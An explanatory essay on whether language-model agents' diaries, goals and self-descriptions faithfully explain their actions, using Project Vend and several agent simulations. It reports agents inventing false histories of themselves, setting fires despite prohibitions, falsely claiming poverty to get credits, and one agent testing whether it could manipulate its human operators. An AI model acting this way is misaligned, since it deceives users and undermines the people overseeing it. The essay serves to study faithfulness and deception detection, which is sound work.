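# Do language-model agents' stated goals and self-descriptions explain what they do?

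## What agents say about themselves, and what it means for a self-report to be faithful

A language-model agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model receives text about its surroundings and writes text in reply, and the program carries out part of that reply as actions, such as sending a message or changing a price. Researchers and companies leave such agents running for long periods, from a few simulated days to several real weeks, sometimes with several agents in one shared environment. The agents write a lot about themselves, including plans, daily goals, diary entries, lessons learned and statements of who they are and what they value. A language model can write a convincing account of behaviour without access to what produced it, so these texts may not give the causes of what the agent did, even when they read like explanations.

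An episode from the spring of 2025 illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes how the AI company and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, ordered from wholesalers and dealt with customers (Anthropic employees) over Slack.

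On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius wrote about a conversation on restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius replied that it would look for other restocking services. During the night it wrote that it had gone to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign the original contract. The next morning, 1 April, it told customers that it would deliver their orders by hand, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place, at which someone had supposedly told it that it had been modified to believe it was a real person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation, stopped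 claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

Claudius's explanation is false, but it is plausible because it fits the date and attributes the strange claims to something Claudius could not have observed. Anthropic does not know what set off the confusion or how the agent recovered. The company mentions that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive (Claudius was using Slack, though its operators had told it that it was using email) but does not claim that this was the trigger. We can't estimate from one episode with one model of early 2025 how often such things happen, but the episode shows that an agent can write a false history of itself into its own records and then act normally.

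### The agent loop

The agent's loop begins with the prompt, the standing instructions that the designer writes. According to Claudius's prompt, it owned a vending machine, its task was to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Next comes an observation, such as a customer's message or the result of a web search. The model then writes an action, sometimes along with reasoning text about the situation. The action is usually a call to a tool, a function that the program makes available. The program executes the call and returns the result as the next observation. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026), the models' prompt contained little more than instructions to analyse each tool response, decide on the next call, execute it, and continue until the task was complete.

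Memory allows the cycle to run for weeks. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the shop's full history would not have fit. Claudius therefore had tools for keeping notes, for instance on its balances and projected cash flow, and for checking them later. Simulations differ in what the agent writes down and how the notes get back into the prompt, but almost every long run needs some system like this.

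*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes how a standard language model with fixed parameters produces text. The tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model has processed so far determine its internal state, which determines a score for every possible next token. A selection rule then picks either the highest-scoring token or one drawn at random with the scores as weights, and the chosen token joins the history from which the model computes the next one. An agent writes a sentence about itself by the same process it uses to write a price or an order for crisps, and that sentence then becomes part of the input for computing whatever comes next.

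### Five kinds of self-report

A self-report here means any statement a model makes about its own goal, reasons, state or character. The most useful way to sort these statements is by when the model writes them, because the timing limits what they could be reports of.

An agent usually has an identity statement before it acts, a text that sets out its values, limits, personality and long-term aims. The designer often writes this statement, which makes it closer to an assignment than to a report. A persona is a character that the designer assigns the agent to play. Agents can also write identity statements themselves, and the description of the blazer and tie was arguably an unplanned example.

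A declared goal also comes before the action and describes what the agent intends to do. One employee questioned whether Claudius should give Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its shop's customers. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and end discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

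Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model produces just before its answer or action. Of the five kinds, it is closest to the decision, so readers easily mistake it for the decision itself. A reflection is a summary or lesson that the agent writes later from its own memories, often in a diary. Claudius's note about the security meeting is a reflection, although the meeting never happened. Finally, somebody may ask the agent, "Why did you do that?" The answer resembles a reflection, except that someone else chooses when and how to ask, and the question is already in the model's context when it answers.

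Shkolnikov describes a guessing game in which a user tells a model to choose a number between 1 and 10 in secret and to reply only "DONE". Some turns later the user asks for the number, and the model answers "7". That answer cannot establish that the model had been holding a 7 all along. If the experimenter plays the game many times with random selection switched off until the final question and switched on for the answer, every run is in exactly the same state up to that question. Yet the answers can differ, so no run can have held a secret number of its own. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice, or a later explanation of it, as evidence that the choice or the reason was already there. Shkolnikov explicitly leaves room for models that do hold a choice or reason in advance, and for a model that strongly favours one number whenever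 someone asks.

Szeider's experiment gives some reason to doubt that agents would report well even if they had to do so while acting, without delay. Four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) had to attach to every tool call a short description of their current state and a rating of how unpleasant it was, from 1 for "at ease" to 7 for "maximum distress". They were asked to submit data that would pass a check, but the program rejected every submission with a new demand, and no model completed the task in 200 runs, including the follow-up conditions. The models also had a tool that, according to its description, reset their internal processing to a baseline. Although the tool did nothing for the task, ratings fell by 1.17 points on average between a call to it and the next call. After a neutrally worded status check, ratings fell less in three of the models and not at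 all in Opus 4.5.

Szeider notes that the ratings may misreport the models' internal states, or may correctly track some internal state that a tool's description can influence. Either way, they are a poor guide to how the work is going. The models were reporting states rather than reasons, and were required to do so on a form, so it remains open whether remarks that agents volunteer behave the same way.

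### Faithful and plausible

The vocabulary for this problem comes from research on explaining the outputs of language-processing models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated two properties that other researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An agent's self-report is therefore faithful if it names what caused the behaviour. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, if engineers add an explanation-writing component to a model and train it on explanations written by people, it will learn to produce what people find reasonable, but nothing in its training ties the text to how the model decided. The same worry applies to self-reports, because language models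 learn from enormous quantities of human writing, which presumably includes many people's explanations of what they did.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Anyone who could would already have to understand the model, and so wouldn't need the explanation. Readers' judgements measure only plausibility. Usefulness doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking explanations would accompany the right answers, but the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model works. So if an agent's diary is coherent, detailed and in character, that shows only that it is plausible. Evidence about causes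 has to come from elsewhere, such as the action log (the environment's own record of what the agent did) or an experiment that alters the supposed cause.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against setting too high a standard for faithfulness. An explanation approximates the real process and loses information, so the two will always differ on some inputs. Most tests work by finding such inputs, and on a yes-or-no standard every method of explanation would eventually fail. Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and range of inputs. This seems right for agents too. A self-report that names the main cause and omits two minor ones is more useful than one that names none, and an agent could easily be reliable about why it ordered lemonade but very unreliable about why it gave a discount.

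There is a further complication when the cause in question is supposed to be a reason. The philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), reprinted a paper of 1963 that deals with exactly this. A reason, for Davidson, pairs a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with a belief that the action at hand is of that kind. One of his examples, which he takes over from another philosopher, is a driver who raises an arm as he approaches a turn. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is the way to do it. So he has a reason, and in its light the action is sensible. None of this shows that he raised his arm for that reason; he may have been waving to a friend. A person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, while the reason has nothing to do with why he did it. What is missing is whatever stands behind the word "because",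 and Davidson argued that it is a causal connection. (He calls explanations by the agent's real reason "rationalizations", without the word's usual suggestion of an excuse.)

Not everyone accepts that the reason someone acts on must be a cause of the action. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* contains the reply that Davidson needs an additional notion, the strength of a motive, to explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another, and that his opponents can use the same notion without bringing in causes. The dispute matters less for software. Whether a language model has attitudes and beliefs at all is contested, but the distinction doesn't depend on this. A line in the prompt, a customer's plea and a habit from training might each make an action look sensible, though perhaps only one of them made any difference. With an agent, unlike with the driver, we can restore the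 same context, take out the line and run the model again.

The shop's discounts are an example. Claudius could no doubt have given a plausible business reason for each one, such as customer loyalty. Anthropic speculates that the model was far too willing to grant requests because it had been trained as a helpful assistant. If so, customer loyalty might justify the discounts but would not explain why Claudius gave them.

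### The same problem in people

People can misreport the causes of their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which doubled the frequency of particular answers in a later word-association task, from 10% to 20%. For example, memorising "ocean" and "moon" made students more likely to name the detergent Tide. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but when asked why they had said "Tide", they talked about their mothers' laundry or the look of the box. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people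 answer such questions from general theories about what usually causes what, and are right when the true cause is conspicuous and plausible. They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected errors, and that their subjects may sometimes have been right in thinking that another factor mattered more.

Two other lines of work come closer to observing people as they invent explanations. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. *Creative brains* describes one patient whose left hemisphere, which controls speech, received an image of a chicken claw while his right hemisphere received a winter scene. His right hand pointed to a picture of a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. Although the snow had not been shown to his speaking hemisphere, he explained without hesitation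 that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken coop. (Later work suggests that the two halves are less isolated than this case implies. *Visual integration across fixation* notes that such patients can report in words that something appeared anywhere in their field of view.) Healthy people do something similar. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times per participant, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked for the reasons behind the choice. Participants noticed at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%, and in no more than 26% by the most generous count. Independent raters found the reasons people gave for choices they had not made just as confident, detailed and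 emotional as their reasons for real ones. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had.

Researchers still disagree about what these studies imply about introspection. *Telling Just What We Know (2025)* argues that the shoppers' failure to report the position of the stockings was not a failure of introspection, because introspection is directed at the decision process itself and the position was a cause acting on that process. That may be right, but the interviewers had asked the shoppers why they chose as they did, and their answers missed a factor with a large effect. Even a correct answer would have been weak evidence of introspection if Nisbett and Wilson are right that people can reach one by common sense, since an observer could have reached it the same way. A model that gives the right reason for its action may likewise be guessing well rather than using privileged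 access, meaning knowledge of itself that an observer with the same behavioural evidence lacks.

### Two questions about one statement

So far the question has been whether a statement correctly names the cause of what the agent did. A second question, easily confused with the first, is whether the statement, once written, changes what the agent does next. The two questions can have different answers, as an invented example shows.

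Suppose a customer begs a shop agent for cheaper crisps on Monday, and the agent cuts the price. When experimenters rerun Monday without the customer's message, the price stays the same, so the message caused the cut. That evening the agent writes in its diary, "Reduced the crisps because they were close to their expiry date." This is false; the crisps were good for months. On Tuesday morning the program loads the diary into the agent's context. The agent reads the entry, finds some yoghurts that expire on Wednesday, and halves their price. When the experimenters delete the entry and rerun Tuesday, the yoghurts stay at full price, so the false explanation of Monday's price cut helped cause Tuesday's. If someone now asks the agent why the yoghurts are cheap, and it answers that the shop reduces goods close to their expiry date, the answer is true because the agent acted on the false entry.

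The second question also has a precise form. Let s be the statement and s′ an altered version of it. The causal effect of s on some later action a is the difference

P(a | context containing s) − P(a | the same context with s′ in place of s),

where P is the probability that the agent takes the action. It is a difference in probabilities because the model may select its tokens at random, so a single rerun proves little. Nothing in the formula depends on whether s is true.

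Claudius's note about the security meeting may have worked like the diary entry. The agent stopped claiming to be a person after it had written the note and given the explanation to employees, and Shkolnikov points out that such text conditions the model's later states. But nobody reran the morning of 1 April without the note, so its effect is unknown. By contrast, the agent's sensible plan to abolish discount codes seems to have had no lasting effect on what it did. A false record can also change what people remember. In *From change blindness to choice blindness*, participants who had received the wrong picture often remembered it later as the one they had chosen.

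The two questions are more closely related for a declared goal or a chain of thought, because the text comes before the action and can help cause it. If changing a stated goal changes the action, the goal was part of what produced the action, and the statement is faithful to that extent. It may still omit most of the causes. For example, a stated wish to please customers could slightly change a price that is mostly determined by an unstated habit from training. The same inference doesn't work for a reflection, which is written after the action it describes. An experimenter who has measured how strongly Monday's diary affects the agent on Tuesday still has to find out separately what happened on Monday.

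## Finding where each statement enters the agent's decision loop

An investigator can answer some questions about a self-report without an experiment, by reading the agent's program and prompt. These show whether the designer or the agent wrote the statement, whether it came before or after the action, and whether the program ever feeds the text back to the model.

Knowing where a statement enters the loop mostly helps rule out explanations. A note that an agent writes after cutting a price cannot have caused that cut. If the model never sees the note again, the note cannot cause a later cut either. One habit from training might produce both the note and the next cut, but then deleting the note would make no difference. When an agent repeats a statement that its designer wrote, it may simply be copying its instructions, which takes no self-knowledge. Knowing where a statement enters cannot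 show that it had an effect, because a model can ignore text in its context, as Claudius apparently did with its plan to end discount codes.

### Plans that become actions

*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a simulated town that many later simulations borrow from. ChatGPT runs all 25 of the town's characters. The researchers wrote one paragraph about each character's identity, including its occupation and relationships. The program puts a short description of this kind into every prompt, so the model always has it when choosing an action (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

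Everything that happens to a character afterwards goes into a memory stream, a dated list in plain language of what the agent has perceived, done and thought. The list soon becomes too long for the context window, so the program has to pick the entries that the model will see. It gives each memory m a score relative to the current situation q:

score(m, q) = α₁ · recency(m) + α₂ · importance(m) + α₃ · relevance(m, q)

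The recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the memory. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10. Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the memory and the situation, which the program calculates from numerical representations of the two texts. The program rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1, and the researchers set every weight α to 1. The program then fills the available space in the prompt with the highest-scoring memories.

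Suppose a character wrote two days ago that it cares most about its research, and saw an hour ago that the fridge was empty. A neighbour now asks about its plans for the evening. Using invented numbers, say the remark about research scores 0.5 for recency, 0.9 for importance and 0.8 for relevance, for a total of 2.2. The observation about the fridge scores 1.0, 0.1 and 0.4, for a total of 1.5, and may not make it into the prompt. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, which makes it easier to retrieve again. An agent's opinion of itself could become entrenched in this way, whether or not it was right to begin with.

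The remark about research is an example of a reflection. The program prompts the model for reflections when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model first reads the 100 most recent memories and proposes general questions about them. The program then retrieves memories relevant to those questions, and the model draws conclusions from them, citing the entries it relied on. These citations show what was in the model's context when it wrote the reflection, but not what was in its context when it acted or which part of that context affected the action.

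At the start of a day, before the character acts, the model drafts a plan with five to eight broad items, then breaks these into blocks of about an hour and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (2023) describes this as planning from coarse to fine, with a summary of the agent as one of the inputs. The character then carries out the next step unless something it perceives leads the model to react and make a new plan. Park and colleagues feed both plans and reflections back into the memory stream so that they influence later behaviour.

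For much of the day, then, the program takes a character's next step directly from its plan. A character that planned to paint from two until three does so for this reason, so the match between plan and behaviour is no evidence that the agent knows itself well. Someone who edited the plan could still expect the behaviour to change, at least until the next interruption.

The source of a plan's content also matters. In one run, a user told one agent that it wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two days of game time, the agents passed on invitations, asked each other out on dates to the party and turned up together at the right time. If someone had asked the host why it was inviting people, "because I want to throw a party" would have been a faithful answer. But the wish came from the user, and an observer who saw only the diary and the invitations would probably have attributed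 it to the agent.

Park and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of it. They interviewed agents about their memories, their plans and themselves, and human evaluators ranked the answers by how believable they were. The full design ranked first. Answers were less believable without reflection, less believable still without reflection or planning, and least believable when the agent also had no access to its memory of observations. The researchers say this establishes causal effects, and in a sense it does, but the effects are on how believable the interview answers are. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the evaluators measured something close to plausibility. The reduced versions also answered from memories that the full version had collected. Nobody ran the town without reflections, so we can't tell from the comparison whether reflections changed what the characters did. Believable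 answers were also not always accurate, and among the most common errors were invented embellishments of things the agent did remember.

### Speech and action from separate modules

In Smallville, a single plan guides most of what a character does. Altera, a company that builds agents for the game Minecraft, wanted its agents to think, talk and move at the same time, as human players do. Its technical report, *Project Sid* (2024), describes an agent with ten modules that run in parallel at different speeds and read from and write to a shared record of the agent's state. Some modules generate goals, while others handle speech or carry out skills in the game.

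Parallel modules can contradict each other. The report gives the example of Abby, an agent with one language-model call for chatting and another for choosing actions. Another agent, Bob, asks Abby for a pickaxe. The chat call produces "Sure thing!" while the action call selects "explore", and Abby wanders off. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he does not have. The chat call had no part in choosing the action and no information about what the action call would select. Abby's reply was therefore not a lie, and she did not change her mind, because there was never an intention to hand over the pickaxe.

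Altera notes that producing speech and action in a single call would be the simplest remedy, but finds this impractical once an agent also has to control its gaze, facial expression and individual body parts. It instead added a module called the Cognitive Controller, which receives a selection of the information in the shared record, makes the high-level decision and broadcasts it to the other modules. Speech in particular is made to depend strongly on this decision. If the controller chooses to explore, the speech module receives that decision, so its input includes a reason to refuse when Bob asks for the pickaxe.

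The report compares uncoordinated modules with patients like the one who explained a shovel by a chicken coop, whose two hands may fight each other. Giving the modules a common decision makes an agent more likely to do what it says it will do, but, like that patient, the agent can still be wrong about why. Altera's designers choose which information reaches the controller, and they say they can make agents highly sociable by always letting social information through. Such an agent might explain that it came over to chat because it enjoys company, without mentioning the designers' choice.

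A false statement can mislead the agent that made it, even when nobody else hears it. Altera's other example is a villager who, when someone asks what it is eating, answers "a bagel" although it is eating nothing. The answer enters later prompts, and the agent concludes that it does not need to look for food. The false diary entry about expiring crisps misled its agent in the same way, but after a longer delay. To counter this, Altera added an "action awareness" module, which lets an agent compare the result it expected from an action with the result it observed. Agents with the full design collected an average of 17 different kinds of item in half an hour, and agents without the module collected fewer. So agents seem to do better when their record of events includes something other than their own statements.

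One of Altera's experiments comes closer to testing whether an agent acts on what it believes. A chef with limited food stood among four hungry characters who liked or disliked the chef to varying degrees. Over six repeats, the chef gave more food to the characters it thought valued it most. We would expect this if the chef's assessments of the characters guided how it shared the food. But the chef had also heard the characters talk, and those conversations could have affected its assessments and its sharing separately.

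### The prompt in Emergence World

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. In four of the towns, all the agents used the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth town mixed the four. All five towns had the same roles, rules, starting conditions and more than 120 tools, including tools for voting at the town hall and setting buildings on fire. The researchers published the prompt, so a reader can trace most kinds of statement to their source.

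The program assembles a new prompt at the start of every turn. The agent's profession appears near the beginning, with a role description of a few sentences that ends with its long-term goal, called its "north star", followed by a numbered list of personality traits. The designers supplied all of this, although agents have some ways to change their personality later. The north star of Flora, the town's resource strategist, is an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. If Flora says on the tenth day that idleness should cost something, it may be paraphrasing a sentence from that turn's prompt.

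Agents can add another layer themselves with a tool called "add_to_soul", which records a fundamental value or defining conviction. The designers asked agents to use it very rarely. The program shows all the soul entries on every later turn until the agent removes them, and the template describes them as truths that override all other context. Of the things an agent writes about itself, these entries can affect its later actions most directly. That makes them good candidates for an experiment that deletes or alters them, though an entry could influence the agent's actions without describing the agent accurately.

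The diary influences the agent's decisions less directly. An agent uses one tool to write an entry and has to call another to read it, and the template has no section for diary text. The template does have sections for memories and for compressed summaries of past experiences and conversations, which the agent receives without asking. Unless one of those summaries repeats a diary entry, the entry can affect the agent only after the agent looks it up. Searching the log for a call to the reading tool is therefore a good first step in checking whether a diary entry changed an agent's behaviour.

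An agent ends each turn by recording its mood. The designers require a phrase of two or three words, such as "quietly content", and the call that records it ends the turn at once. The phrase comes after everything else the agent did that turn, so it cannot have caused any of it. It probably has little effect on the next turn either, because the template's summary of the agent's current state covers activity, location, company and unread messages but not mood. If an agent punched a neighbour and then recorded "righteously angry", the phrase would look like the reason for the punch even though it was added afterwards. In the same way, 15 days of these phrases will look like an emotional history that explains the agent's actions.

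The designers also told agents not to mention their internal tools, inner workings, memory numbers or personality in their speech or thoughts, presumably to keep them in character. This makes it much harder to learn from what the agents say why they act as they do. Suppose an agent turns down a colleague's proposal because its list of traits says it holds grudges. It isn't allowed to give that reason, so it has to give another, and a language model can always find some objection to a proposal. Readers can't easily work out the real reason for themselves, because the paper's appendix prints the role descriptions in full but has only placeholders for the traits.

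The stated reasons may still be true, since an agent could leave out its personality and correctly name the insult that set it off. But the omission is systematic, and personality is a likely cause that appears in the prompt on every turn. It is unclear whether the ban covers diaries, which are neither speech nor obviously thoughts. The agents have few other places for a candid account, because the designers told them that they must communicate only through tools and that the program discards the text of their final response.

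### Mira and Flora

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* describes how two of these agents, Mira and Flora, declared each other romantic partners, became disillusioned with how their town was governed and set fire to several buildings despite explicit prohibitions. Mira then regretted what they had done, separated from Flora and lobbied to be switched off. Before that, Mira had started testing whether posts on a virtual billboard could manipulate the human operators. ThePrint wrote that the agents had the power to make their own life decisions, and that Mira was sad about what was happening.

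According to Live Science, the researchers attribute the crimes to the time the models had to evolve distinct personalities. But the designers had already given the agents personalities by their first turn, and the all-Grok town had its first fights within hours. In the same article, Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of Pathway AI, warned against assuming that agents in an open-ended environment are autonomous, since specific guidance often dictates what they do. The prompt shows how far this applies to Mira and Flora.

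Mira's experiments are the easiest part to explain, because its instructions call for them. Its role as a behaviour analyst is to run social experiments, set up trust tests, spread strategic information and document its hypotheses and results. Its "north star" goal is to model agent behaviour well enough to engineer specific outcomes. All agents also read that scientific exploration is the richest calling in their world and that they have a civic duty to post on the billboard. Agents in the all-Claude town ran social experiments too, some of which involved spreading claims they knew to be false.

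Mira's role description calls for experiments but mentions only agents, not people. *EMERGENCE WORLD* counts Mira's tests on the operators as part of an awareness of the simulation's limits that Emergence AI did not explicitly program. That seems fair, but the prompt already hinted that something existed outside the town. It begins by telling the agent that it is an advanced AI agent, names the model that powers its "brain", and ends by promising secrets to uncover in Emergence World "and beyond". An agent with these hints and orders to experiment does not need a motive of its own to try a billboard post on its operators. We do not know whether Mira would have done it without the hints.

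The romance also has an obvious source in the prompt. Under a heading about bias toward action, the designers urged agents in capital letters to use physical interactions, and listed "hug, kiss, flirt". They told agents who felt strongly about someone to show it physically. Kissing and flirting are also rewarded, because they help replenish Influence, a need that each agent must keep topped up. The tool for declaring relationships has 20 types, including "romantic partner". The prompt therefore explains why there was a romance at all, but not why Mira and Flora chose each other or why the relationship became important enough to shape what either of them did later.

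Arson is much harder to trace to the prompt. The designers prohibited it, and neither agent's role calls for it. Flora's instructions include using resources to build loyalty or destabilise rivals, but this concerns credits. The list of ways to gain Influence includes intimidation and punching (with the warning that violence is criminal) but not burning a building. An agent following its instructions as closely as possible would have had no particular reason to start a fire.

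One passage might have contributed. In the published text, the prohibitions on violence and theft appear in the prompt and again in the tool descriptions, but the one on arson appears only in the description of the arson tool. That description calls arson an extreme criminal act and then adds "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This makes having one of three motives the condition for using the tool. An agent that had come to describe itself as vengeful could take the sentence as permission. It could also have taken the vocabulary of its explanation from there. A story in which disillusioned lovers burn down the town fits the tool description very well, so it would be plausible whether or not disillusionment had anything to do with the arson.

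The wording cannot be the whole explanation, because agents in the all-Claude town had the same tool with the same description and committed no crimes. In the mixed town, Mira and Flora both ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Akkil and colleagues attribute 25 arsons to Mira and, in different parts of the paper, either 28 or 56 to Flora. Something about the model evidently matters, but a tendency of the model, the list of motives, Flora's instruction to destabilise rivals and a grievance that built up over many days could all have contributed, perhaps only in combination. Separating them would require removing the sentence about motives, restarting the town several times and counting the fires. Akkil and colleagues plan controlled changes of input for later work, and Emergence AI states that it does not present these episodes as causal claims about the models.

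Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, although the designers had told agents that their ultimate goal was to live, explore and thrive. Nothing in the prompt recommended this, but the platform let agents remove one of their number by a 70% vote, so Mira did not have to invent the means. (The Guardian, as quoted by ThePrint, reported that other agents had drafted an "agent removal act" on their own.) According to Emergence AI, Mira's diary described the vote as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Emergence AI does not mention whether Mira wrote this before or after voting. The entry could have influenced the decision only if Mira wrote it beforehand, and it was either still in the model's context or Mira read it again before the vote.

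### An identity that the agent can edit

Once an agent in Emergence World has changed its personality, it takes some work to tell which parts of its identity come from the designers. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that keeps the designers' text separate from the agent's changes. Its 25 agents, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, live on a desert grid with too little water for everyone. The program stores two versions of each agent's profile, which contains its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The initial profile never changes. The current profile starts as a copy of it, which the agent can rewrite. For example, a water-trader named Hale started with a boundary against seizing by force what it could sell, and in one run it eventually described itself as capable of self-deception. Comparing the two profiles immediately shows which of these statements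 the designers wrote.

The program shows the agent both its initial and revised profiles at every decision. This keeps the agent from losing track of its assigned character, but it also makes it hard to tell what a revision does. If an agent deletes its boundary against stealing and still doesn't steal, the revision may have no effect on its behavior, or the original boundary may still have its effect because the agent sees it every turn. Ng and colleagues add that the model may infer from seeing two versions of a self side by side that change is expected. They propose a comparison in which the agent does not see its initial profile while reflecting.

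Agents can revise the current profile only during reflection, which is triggered by a rule similar to the one in Smallville. When an agent records a memory, it rates the memory's importance from 1 to 10, and the program prompts it to reflect once the ratings of new memories add up to a threshold. The system prompt includes this rule and an instruction to score honestly. An agent that rates its experiences as more important therefore gets more opportunities to conclude that they have changed it. In short runs, five of 25 agents revised their identity with a threshold of 40, two with a threshold of 80, and one with a threshold of 150. An unchanged profile may only mean that the agent's ratings had not reached the threshold, or that the agent died of thirst before they could.

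MicroVerse also has an unusually clear example of a declared goal. With each action, an agent can submit an intention, a single line about what it is trying to do, and the program repeats this line on every later turn until the agent replaces it. The agent can also attach a short rationale for the action. Ng and colleagues list the current intention among the contents of the decision message, but not past rationales. An intention can therefore influence many later actions, while a rationale seems to have no influence after the turn in which the agent writes it.

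The rationale may not affect the action in the same turn either. The agent submits the action, rationale and intention in one message, and the system prompt mentions the action first. If the model writes them in that order, it has already written "attack" when it starts to give a reason for attacking. Earlier reasoning might have determined both, but the rationale itself would still come too late to affect the action. One time stamp per turn is therefore not always enough, and an investigator needs to know the order of the text within the message.

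The table lists the main kinds of statement in the four systems. "Yes" in the last column means only that a statement can reach later decisions.

| System | Statement | Who writes it | When | Does the model see it again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | Identity description | Designer | Before the run | Yes, in every prompt |
| Generative Agents | Daily plan | Agent, sometimes from a user's suggestion | Before the actions | Yes, as the source of the next step |
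| Generative Agents | Reflection | Agent | After events, once importance ratings pass the threshold | When the retrieval score is high enough |
| Project Sid | Controller's decision | Agent's central module | Before speech and action | Yes, broadcast to other modules |
| Project Sid | Spoken promise | Agent's speech module | Alongside the action | Yes, through stored conversations |
| Emergence World | Role, north star and initial personality | Designer | Before the run | Yes, on every turn |
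| Emergence World | Soul entry | Agent | At any point in a turn | Yes, on every later turn until removed |
| Emergence World | Diary entry | Agent | At any point in a turn | Only if the agent looks it up or a summary repeats it |
| Emergence World | Mood phrase | Agent | After the turn's last action | Not listed in the published prompt |
| MicroVerse | Initial profile | Designer | Before the run | Yes, at every decision |
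| MicroVerse | Current profile | Designer at first, then agent | Revised during reflection | Yes, at every decision |
| MicroVerse | Intention | Agent | In the same message as an action | Yes, until replaced |
| MicroVerse | Rationale | Agent | In the same message as an action | Not listed in the decision message |
| MicroVerse | Memory note | Agent | In the same message as an action | Index entry always, full text on request |

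## Comparing diaries, goals and claims with the action log

On the tenth day in Emergence World's mixed town, an agent named Kade accused Flora of burning Kade's home twice, the library twice and 27 buildings altogether. Kade then stole credits from Flora twice. The simulation logs every fire and who set it, so anyone with the log can check the accusation. The message suggests that Kade stole for revenge, but the log can't confirm this because it doesn't record agents' reasons.

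To check an agent's words against the log, the investigator first breaks a diary entry, plan or message into separate claims about events or the state of the world, such as "I have no credits left". The investigator then compares each claim with the record for the moment when the agent made it. If the agent said at noon that it had no credits, and it had none then, the claim was true even if the agent had five an hour later. Finally, the investigator sorts the claims into those the log confirms, those it contradicts and those it neither confirms nor contradicts.

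A contradicted claim is false, but it isn't necessarily a lie. The agent may have relied on an old note or misread a message. Calling it a lie requires at least some evidence that the agent had the correct information when it made the claim.

### False poverty in Emergence World

Akkil and colleagues made this comparison for all five of their towns. They had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions, including private diary entries and plans, and flag any that looked deceptive. It flagged 81. The researchers then checked each one against the credit ledger, the balances the program reported when agents recharged or stole, and the records of proposals, votes and tool calls.

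| Town | Flagged | False claims of poverty | Other false claims | Declared experiments | Not deception | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents pay credits to recharge their energy and die if it runs out, so they have a reason to beg. In a typical case, an agent told several others that it had no credits, would soon shut down and needed one credit from each of them. The ledger showed that it had credits to spend. In the Grok town, Mira announced that its energy was at 0% and it was dying, but it held about 15 credits and never used them to recharge.

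The program shows agents their balance at the start of every turn, so Mira had the correct figure in its context. Mira also repeated the claim over a long enough period for the researchers to rule out an outdated prompt. This makes an innocent mistake unlikely, but Mira's motive is still unclear because the ledger is consistent with three explanations. Mira may have wanted more credits, it may have made the appeal as one of the social experiments its role called for, or it may have continued in the manner of its earlier messages.

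The Claude town had the most verified cases of false poverty and no recorded crimes. Akkil and colleagues count only successful punches, thefts and arsons as crimes, and an agent can deceive its neighbours without doing any of these. The crime record alone would therefore give a very misleading impression of the town's honesty. The first week of observation would too, since the classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town before the tenth day.

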